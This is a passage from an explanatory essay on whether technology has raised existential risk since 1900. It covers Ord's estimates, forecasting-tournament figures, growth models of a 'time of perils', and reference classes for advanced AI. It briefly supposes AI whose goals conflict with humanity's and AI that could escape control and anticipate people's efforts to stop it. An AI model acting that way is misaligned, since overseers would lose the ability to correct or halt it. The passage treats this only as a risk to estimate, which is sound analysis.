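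No comparable record exists for dangers that people created. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, too short a time to rule out a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead offer a rough illustration. They take Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity. The extinction risk in 1962 would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest natural limit. With Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 1 in 100,000, which is slightly below the stricter limit for *Homo sapiens* but about nine times the limit based on the genus *Homo*.

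### Ord's 1 in 6

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. He attributed more than half of that risk to AI whose goals conflict with those of humans (1 in 10). He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and from natural causes at 1 in 10,000. He assigned most of the rest to other future technologies and unforeseen dangers.

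Nearly all of this risk comes from technologies that were at an early stage or did not exist in 2000. Nuclear war and climate change together account for about 1 in 500, which is 20 times Ord's figure for natural causes. On this view, the older technologies did raise existential risk, but only from almost nothing to about 0.2%.

Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He gave no new numbers because his earlier estimates were rounded to about the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. The nuclear risk rose because of the war in Ukraine and the likely end of New START. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction had also pulled out.

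Ord found the changes in pandemic risk mixed. Companies had produced COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky experiments on pathogens continued. He found the changes in AI risk mixed too. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and governments had started to pay attention to AI risk, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Ord also thought language models might level off near the ability of the best humans, but later progress has made that much less likely.

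Estimates of climate risk fell for two reasons. Countries lowered their expected emissions, which reduced the danger. Scientists also narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, which means that the danger had been smaller all along. Only the change in expected emissions counts as a fall in risk over time, because the narrower range lowers the estimate for 1985 as well as for today.

### The forecasting tournament

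The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to get better estimates than one author's judgment. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions, first alone and then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The institute then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and later showed each team what the others had written. Forecasters could revise their answers at every stage, and many spent dozens of hours on them.

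Nobody can pay a prize in 2022 for a correct forecast about 2100. For the distant questions, the institute rewarded people who best predicted what the other participants would answer. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, sets the superforecasters' median answers beside Ord's. (The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament.)

| Cause | At least a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
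|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which is narrower than Ord's definition. The superforecasters gave a separate estimate for extinction from all causes, and their median estimates for the five listed causes add up to less than half of it. Medians don't have to add up, but a gap this large shows how rough the figures are.

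Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. They estimated that nuclear war was 17 times as likely as natural disasters to cause extinction. People who doubt Ord's numbers can therefore still believe that technology raised the risk.

The experts were more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives their median estimate as 20% for a global catastrophe from any cause and 6% for extinction. The two groups differed most on AI, where Hadshar gives the AI experts' median as 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. They were much closer on nuclear war.

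Four months of discussion changed few forecasters' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the forecasters were looking for evidence to confirm their views, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

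The experts may not have been typical either. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

### What the first results showed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide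 from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The results therefore don't show which group is more likely to be right about 2100.

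There is some reason to think that the superforecasters' figure for AI is too low by their own standards. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. AI has since progressed much faster than most of them expected, so many would presumably now give an answer closer to 1%.

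### Newer assessments

The US Congress asked for a government assessment of six dangers, which AEI's *Global Existential Risks* lists as AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The research organization RAND produced the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). According to RAND's summary, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), overall risk has increased in recent years and will probably increase further over the coming decade, although RAND expects the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay constant or fall. This supports the view that risk is rising now, but a comparison with recent years can't show whether it is higher than in 1960 or 1985.

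The newest figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years, under two assumptions about AI.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Caused by AI, by 2050 | Caused by AI, by 2100 | AI's share of the risk from all causes |
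|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 5% | 10% | about 67% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the experts' median estimate of the risk from all causes by 2100 is 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. If it progresses slowly, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. Both 5% figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly. These experts therefore seem to think that the dangers people already faced before AI carry about a 1-in-20 chance of global catastrophe this century, and that AI could triple that chance.

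### Engineered pandemics

The tournament also asked about smaller pandemics, defined as those that kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people today) within five years. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converted the answers into yearly risks. Superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.25% chance of causing such a pandemic by 2030 and a 1.5% chance by 2050. Spreading the difference over the 20 years between those dates gives about 0.06% a year.

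| Forecast | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Superforecasters expect the risk from engineered pathogens to rise by about half after 2030, and experts expect it to nearly double. Clancy calls this weak evidence, because the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity. The increase since 1900 is more certain, because nobody could engineer a pathogen then.

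Large pandemics may be no more likely than they were a century ago, even if the risk from engineered pathogens is rising. Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is about 0.55% for that time. For 2030–2050, the superforecasters' two figures add up to 0.12% a year and the experts' to 0.56%. The risk of a pandemic on this scale will still be much lower than in 1918 if the superforecasters are right, but will return to about its 1918 level if the experts are. This comparison is rough because the thresholds don't match exactly and the historical estimate depends on old counts of outbreaks.

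### The answer for each size of event

| Size of event | 1900 | 1960 | 1985 | Today | Change since 1900 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-death event (at least one million deaths) | Famine, epidemics, war | Famine in China, influenza, war | War, famine, epidemics | Pandemics, war, wartime famine | Down | Strong for famine, moderate for epidemics, weak for war |
| Global catastrophe (a tenth of humanity) | Plague or another extreme epidemic | Nuclear war | Nuclear war, with nuclear winter | Nuclear war, pandemics, AI | Probably up; unclear since 1985 | Weak to moderate |
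| Existential catastrophe | Natural causes | Natural causes, nuclear war | Nuclear war, natural causes | AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war | Very probably up | Strong for the natural baseline, weak for today's level |

Mass-death events have become less likely despite population growth, mainly because of better food supplies and medicine. But statisticians still disagree about whether large wars have become rarer, because so few have occurred.

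Some estimates suggest that the risk of a global catastrophe might hardly have changed since 1900, despite the invention of the hydrogen bomb. The tournament's figures for all causes, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.12% a year for superforecasters and 0.29% for experts. For 1900, one estimate is about 0.1% a year, because the Black Death is the only candidate for a global catastrophe in roughly the last thousand years. Extending the epidemic curve of Marani and colleagues, with the outbreak rate of 1918, gives about 0.24%.

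But both historical figures are probably too high for 1900. Plague broke out again in the 1890s, and steamships carried it to every inhabited continent. Over several decades it killed about 12 million people, or under 1% of humanity, most of them in India. An epidemic on the scale of the Black Death had evidently become much less likely. By 1960, however, carrying out American war plans alone would have killed about a fifth of humanity, and two years later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war for two weeks. The risk was almost certainly higher in 1960 than in 1900.

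Since 1985 the worst possible nuclear war has become smaller, but new dangers from AI and engineered pathogens have appeared. The risk of a global catastrophe is lower than in 1985 if these new dangers are minor, but higher if the experts' figures for AI are right.

Technology can't have removed more natural extinction risk than there was. If natural causes had at most a 1-in-8,700 chance per century of ending humanity, any human-made risk above that level would have raised the total. The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war alone, about 1 in 1,350 by 2100, is well above it. With the looser limit of 1 in 870, nuclear war alone would not be enough to show a rise, and the conclusion would depend on AI or engineered pathogens.

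### Whether the two cases conflict

People who think risk has fallen point to the warnings, hospitals and trade in food that wealth has paid for, and to cuts in nuclear arsenals. People who think it has risen reply that nothing humans could do in 1900 would have killed billions of people, and now several things could. Often these claims are about events of different sizes, and both are correct.

Whether total expected deaths have fallen depends on how likely and how deadly new catastrophes are. If people today died in famines at the average rate of 1870–1970, about 5 million would die each year. The actual figure is under 200,000, so the decline in famine saves around 5 million lives a year. Superforecasters put the yearly chance of losing at least 800 million people at 0.12%, and experts put it at 0.29%. If such a catastrophe killed 800 million, the expected deaths would be about 1 million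 or 2.3 million a year, and a person would still be safer than in the past. If it killed 2 billion on average, the expected deaths would be 2.4 million or 5.8 million, and the experts' figure would cancel the whole gain from fewer famines.

This calculation leaves out epidemics, ordinary wars, and whatever risk of global catastrophe already existed in 1900. Like any count of expected deaths, it also gives no extra weight to extinction.

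### Natural disasters in a fragile world

The natural baseline may not apply to the modern world. Seth Baum argued in 2023 that it ignores how natural threats could interact with the weak points of modern civilization. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, similarly note that the limits assume people are as vulnerable as they were in the Stone Age. People now depend on power grids and fertilizer plants, so a moderate volcanic eruption that damaged critical infrastructure could do far more harm than its size suggests.

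Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and that travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. They reply that the limits still help to measure the problem. If a natural disease now had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, modern conditions would have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. Most of that risk would then come from human activity, so it would be evidence that technology has raised total risk.

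Baum's objection about fragility is also stronger for global catastrophes than for extinction. Eight billion people who depend on trade and fertilizer can suffer enormous losses from a shock that foragers would barely have noticed. But they live on every continent and have stores, tools and scientific knowledge, so killing all of them would be much harder than killing a small Stone Age population.

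### How far to trust the numbers

Cremer and Kemp object to putting numbers on existential risk. They say nobody can check a figure like 1 in 6, and printing it gives readers a "false sense of certainty." Ord's figure for AI relies partly on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they consider a poor method. They also argue that the field looks for single hazards that could kill everyone, whereas real disasters spread through weak institutions and bad responses.

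Cremer and Kemp also worry about the definitions, because people disagree about what humanity's long-term potential is. They think much of the field assumes a future of space settlement and enhanced humans that most people never chose. They would separate the study of extinction from the question of which futures are good.

Counting deaths avoids the dispute about values for mass-death events, global catastrophes, and extinction in the narrow sense. Their point about hazards is harder to answer, because most of the tournament's questions take one cause at a time, and a war that starts after a climate disaster could be counted under either cause or neither. Avoiding numbers wouldn't remove the need for judgment, though. Anyone who says that risk has risen or fallen is comparing two quantities, and writing them down at least lets others see where they disagree. One writer on the EA Forum complains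 in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* that published forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten, which is a good reason to treat each forecast as an opinion rather than a measurement.

Forecasters also get almost no feedback on rare disasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field in which results come slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two. The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The effect should be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

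If all of a forecaster's figures are too high by the same factor, the ranking of causes still holds, and nuclear war still ranks as more dangerous than asteroids. The comparison with 1900 is less secure because it compares a forecast for today with a limit estimated from fossils. If the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear war were 100 times too high, the corrected figure would fall below even the strictest natural limit. Their figure for natural disasters, 0.0043% by 2100, is within that limit, which is mildly reassuring, although the true natural risk could be much lower.

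## Why technological growth might raise risk first and lower it later

Even if technology has raised total risk since 1900, the risk may later fall, and it would have to for humanity to last very long. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe is 37% over 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. Carl Sagan thought that some civilizations pass safely through a "time of perils" after inventing technologies that could destroy them. The phrase now refers to the hypothesis that risk is unusually high today and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period.

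In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how much the value of reducing existential risk depends on this hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, every century of human life is equally valuable, and people can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the risk stays at 20% in all later centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because something else will probably end humanity soon. If the risk drops to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. But if the danger lasts for 20 centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would be unlikely to survive long enough to reach the safer period.

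Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to handle its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk by so much. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, but risk falls 200-fold in the example. This comparison is rough, because caring 20 times as much could lower risk by more or less than a factor of 20. Economists have proposed another reason for risk to fall, which requires people to become richer but not wiser.

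### Less time at each level of technology

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, built an early version of the economic argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced it with a simpler model. They begin without any safety policy and let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology. If one plots the hazard rate against time, then:

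chance of survival = e^(−area under the hazard curve)

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years gives an area under the hazard curve of 0.1 and a 90.5% chance of survival. If faster progress takes humanity through the same stage in 50 years, the area halves and the chance of survival rises to 95.1%.

One can also add up the area by level of technology, *A*, instead of by year:

∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

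Here δ is the hazard rate and d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. Dividing by the speed accounts for the time spent at each level of technology, so doubling the speed halves the risk at that level. In this model, faster progress would not be a mistake even if people living through the acceleration saw the yearly danger climb, because each dangerous stage would also end sooner.

Lasting survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero fast enough. Permanent stagnation would not achieve this, because any constant hazard rate above zero eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain. If a shock returned the world to 1924, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine, the hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again. A technological boom that later reverses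 can also add risk, because it exposes people to new dangers without getting them past any of those dangers.

This part of the argument gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that speeding up on this basis alone would mean relying on "blind hope."

### Why richer societies might choose more safety

They therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying to monitor new diseases. *A* now stands for the most that society could consume, and *x* is the share that it actually does:

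consumption = *A* × *x*

hazard rate = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

Because α is positive, the hazard rate rises if technology improves and *x* stays the same. Because β is larger than α, the hazard rate falls if people keep their consumption fixed and put all the gains from new technology into safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling *A* doubles the hazard rate if *x* is unchanged, but halves it if consumption is unchanged.

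How much the planner spends on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by γ. Suppose γ is 2. A person who consumes twice the amount that makes life barely worth living has half the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could bring, and should accept at most a 50% chance of death to get the rest. At ten times that amount, the person has 90% of that wellbeing and should accept at most a 10% chance, because richer people have less to gain from further wealth and more to lose by dying.

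While society is poor, the planner adopts each dangerous technology as it arrives, and the hazard rate rises. Once society is rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an "existential risk Kuznets curve," after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. The result does not require the planner to care much about the distant future. In their simulation, the planner discounts it by 2% a year.

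The curve bends down fast enough for lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1:

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Hazard rate in the long run | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of its earlier value | settles at a constant level | impossible |
| 1 | 50% | falls in proportion to 1/time | impossible |
| 1.5 | 35% | falls exponentially | possible |
| 2 | 25% | falls exponentially | possible |

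At exactly 1, the hazard rate approaches zero so slowly that the area under the curve is infinite. At 1.5, the hazard rate halves each time consumption quadruples. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. One of the studies they cite, by the economist Raj Chetty, found a central value of about 1 and an upper limit of about 2, so the condition is plausible but far from certain.

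Their simulation starts in 1949 and has technology grow by 2% a year. They set the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year, and it peaks around 2050. The chance of lasting survival from today is about 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some inputs to make the graph clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. The simulated planner also does nothing for safety until the peak, whereas real governments have already banned several dangerous products. A different formula for the hazard rate would fix this without changing the long-run result.

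### When faster growth adds risk

Speeding up technology without its safeguards can be disastrous. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology:

hazard rate = *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)²

If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In this example, halting technology completely would be safest, with a 37% chance of survival. Some real safeguards may work like this. For example, rival governments may need decades to learn to trust each other's inspectors, and better computers would not necessarily shorten that time.

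The argument for speed also assumes that the risk is state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because they could go off in any year they exist. Transition risk comes instead from a step in developing something new, such as a first experiment with an altered virus. If 100 experiments each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 90.5%, whether they take ten years or a thousand.

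The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. When γ is above 1, his planner eventually stops developing technology because no further wealth is worth taking the risk again. Jones (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!) reports that he concluded even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people could reasonably accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives. Longer life does not lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does.

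Experiments may also become more dangerous when many happen at once. Suppose one stage of progress takes 100 years at normal speed, with a state risk of 0.1% a year. New experiments add 0.025 to the area under the hazard curve, and this amount doubles whenever the speed doubles.

| Speed | Area from state risk | Area from transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 80.9% |
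| Normal | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88.2% |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90.5% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88.2% |

The safest speed in this example is double the normal one. If the experiments added 0.4 at normal speed instead of 0.025, the safest speed would be half the normal one.

In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, that rate is positive whenever there is any state risk. A positive rate can still be well below today's, so 2PM's case against slowing down doesn't follow from this result.

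Good policy can make faster technological growth safer even when the risk is transitional. A planner who sees many dangerous experiments under way has more reason to pay for protection, and some protection covers all of them at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are working, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the benefit of shared protection and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

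The effect of stopping growth depends on how much of the danger is state risk. In a discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), one commenter suggested that ending growth would remove most of this century's risk. Trammell replied that most of the risk at any given moment probably comes from existing weapons and an already unstable climate. He guessed that if the current hazard rate were 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. Ord's estimate for this century is much higher, and most of it comes from technologies not yet developed.

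Both points can be true, but together they weaken the case for speed. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change total about 1 in 500 per century. If growth stopped and those dangers stayed the same, they would take about 9,000 years to add up to the 1-in-6 risk he expected over the next century. On these figures, permanent stagnation would still eventually lead to catastrophe, but a delay of a few decades would add very little state risk. The benefit of a delay would depend on whether people used it to make the new technologies safer.

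### Whether faster science is worth the danger

The speed of progress matters for more than survival. Clancy also counts gains in income and health, and estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then assumes that science will at some point make deadly engineered viruses much easier to produce. Faster science brings both the benefits and this danger sooner.

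If extinction is impossible, faster science is still worthwhile in his model as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year. That threshold is roughly 12 million extra deaths a year, about a fifth of current annual deaths worldwide. Experts in the forecasting tournament put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.35% for 2030–2050. Such pandemics would have to kill over 40% of humanity on average to reach the threshold. With the superforecasters' figure of 0.06%, no death toll would be high enough.

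The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters', but 140 times the yearly risk of extinction. In one version of his model, slowing science is worthwhile if the experts are right and one values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher if the superforecasters are right.

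Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but the tournament's early results give no reason to trust either group more on extinction. Giving the two groups equal weight means averaging their forecasts, which yields about half the experts' figure. The threshold then rises only to around 200 years of present welfare, and many people would say the future is worth more than that. Uncertainty about which group is right therefore supports more caution than Clancy's conclusion does.

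A more attractive plan would be to speed up useful research and hold back the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, doubted in 1955 that anyone could do this. Clancy quotes him as saying that useful and harmful techniques are so close that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He thought military secrecy lasted perhaps five years and that an attempt to divide whole fields into useful and harmful subjects would fail within ten.

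Ammonia supports von Neumann's view, because the same factories supplied farmers and armies. But he was writing about areas of research, and harmful uses are often easier to separate from useful ones in finished products. Countries kept refrigeration, for example, but gave up CFCs. Clancy adds that even a few years' delay could be valuable if a defense is about to arrive, so one can share von Neumann's pessimism about lasting controls and still try temporary ones.

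### Rivalry and the missing planner

Thorstad calls the economic argument one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has several doubts. One is that the 2020 version ties risk to production and consumption. That suits carbon emissions, but engineered viruses become more dangerous as biology advances, even if nobody consumes more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their 2024 model avoids this objection, and it largely does, because its hazard rate rises with technology itself.

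The model does not resolve the doubt about whether money can always buy safety. Full protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but the same technology could steer one toward Earth, which is why Ord considers deflection research unwise. The formula for the hazard rate excludes such cases by making β larger than α. If β were smaller, people could stop the hazard rate from rising only by consuming less and less, and catastrophe would be unavoidable in the model at any speed of growth.

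Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, has a more serious objection. In a comment that a reader copied into the discussion of the first draft, he writes that treating safety as a single global decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem." A planner who acted for everyone would never have built nuclear weapons, and would have prepared for COVID-19 after SARS. Real governments take risks because they fear falling behind a rival. Becoming richer does not remove that fear, and it lets them buy more weapons.

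Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of getting richer. There is good reason to think policy is poor. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending more on prevention, even without giving special weight to the distant future. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its output. The figure is higher if it includes regulation and efforts against smaller disasters.

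Suppose the planner spent too little because it counted only a twentieth of the value of human survival, as a selfish country with a twentieth of the world's people might. With the simulation's values of β and γ, the long-run hazard rate would be about 11 times as high at each level of technology, but it would still fall at the same speed. The time of perils would be longer and more dangerous, though not permanent. Rivalry could make it permanent, because two governments that each spend more to stay ahead can both become richer and less safe.

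### How well the curve fits past technologies

Rich countries have clearly spent more on safety over time. Clancy cites Jones's evidence that health takes a growing share of both total spending and research, and a 2023 study by Singla that found that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Protection from natural disasters fits this pattern, but it is a favorable case for the model because a country that builds a flood barrier or a warning system gets most of the benefit itself. Bangladesh's cyclone defenses also show that income was not the only cause of better protection.

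Ozone depletion also fits this pattern, since CFC production rose with industrial growth and rich countries restricted it first. The Montreal Protocol benefited the whole world, but the United States expected to avoid enough skin cancer deaths among its own people to make acting worthwhile. The substitutes were also cheap enough that people gave up very little. Ozone is therefore weak evidence that countries would make the large sacrifices the later part of the curve requires.

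Nuclear arsenals fit the curve less well. The number of warheads rose and then fell, but the fall began as the Cold War eased, while the Soviet economy was in trouble. China has expanded its arsenal as it has become richer, and the number of usable warheads worldwide is rising again. Rivalry explains these changes better than income does. The model could still be right if the world has not yet reached the peak, but almost any rise in danger would fit that explanation.

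Carbon emissions have almost stopped growing, so they may be near the top of an inverted U. The danger from warming will not follow the same curve, because warming depends on all past emissions and will continue after emissions peak. In the model, by contrast, the hazard rate depends on present technology and policy, so stricter policy lowers it immediately. A society that waits until it is rich to deal with a danger like warming will still have to live with much of the damage.

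## How well past technologies predict the net effect of advanced AI

The growth models treat technology as a single quantity, so they can't show whether a particular new technology will reduce catastrophic risk, like a vaccine, or increase it, like a hydrogen bomb. Forecasts for advanced AI based on similar past technologies depend on which ones are chosen, and people disagree about which are similar.

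### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that car insurers have data on many similar drivers, so their estimates might vary by only 20% depending on which data they use. Political events are harder to forecast this way. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have been classed as a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and each class would have given a different probability.

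For AI the spread is enormous. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected possible classes for AI that is far more capable than people. These are his weighted averages for some of them:

| Reference class | Implied chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% |
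| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest. The figure for earlier inventions also depends heavily on the starting assumption, because no invention has ended humanity. Estimates of how much AI would end up controlling vary less across the classes, from 5% to 60% of the resources people have today.

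Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is close enough to AI to give a useful estimate of the probability of extinction. They contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* notes that with that much data, people's initial beliefs hardly affect the estimate.

A forecaster's track record can't supply the missing evidence either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities still help because they show who predicts AI progress well.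 They can show who predicts next year's AI well, but that doesn't help much in estimating the risk of a disaster that may never happen.

### Electricity, bombs or computers

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, first compares AI to electricity and the digital computer. This comparison suggests that AI will change economies, armies and politics a great deal, but gradually and at different times in different places. He adds that if AI eventually replaces human labor in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. These are only two cases, and there are no written records of the first.

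Economists who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology still compare it to different precedents. Many cite electrification, whose gains came late but were large. Paul Krugman gives equal weight to the information technology boom of the 1990s, which faded disappointingly early.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible dangers, to the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and to personal computers and the internet for the way it spreads. It concludes that AI is "predictable in its median effects" but has extreme tail risks. Using several precedents seems better than choosing one, since each only has to resemble AI in the respect being forecast. Makrehchi is also reassured that societies eventually absorbed every earlier shock, from the Black Death to nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence, because a society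 that failed to absorb a shock would not have survived to be studied.

Others hold that no past technology is a good comparison for advanced AI, because none acted on its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that people may soon build an AI system "smart enough to develop its own successor" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*), which steam engines, for example, could not do. Losing control of a technology is not entirely new, since a virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads without anyone's help, but a virus can't plan or anticipate how people will try to stop it.

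Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) points out that AI is general-purpose and involves many more actors, especially private companies, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that these disputes are mainly about how to interpret the history of technology, and only partly about computers. This would explain why people with the same technical knowledge reach such different conclusions, and why better knowledge of AI may not settle the disputes soon.

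### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most detailed case for treating AI like past technologies. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They separate three steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest, and they expect it to take decades for AI.

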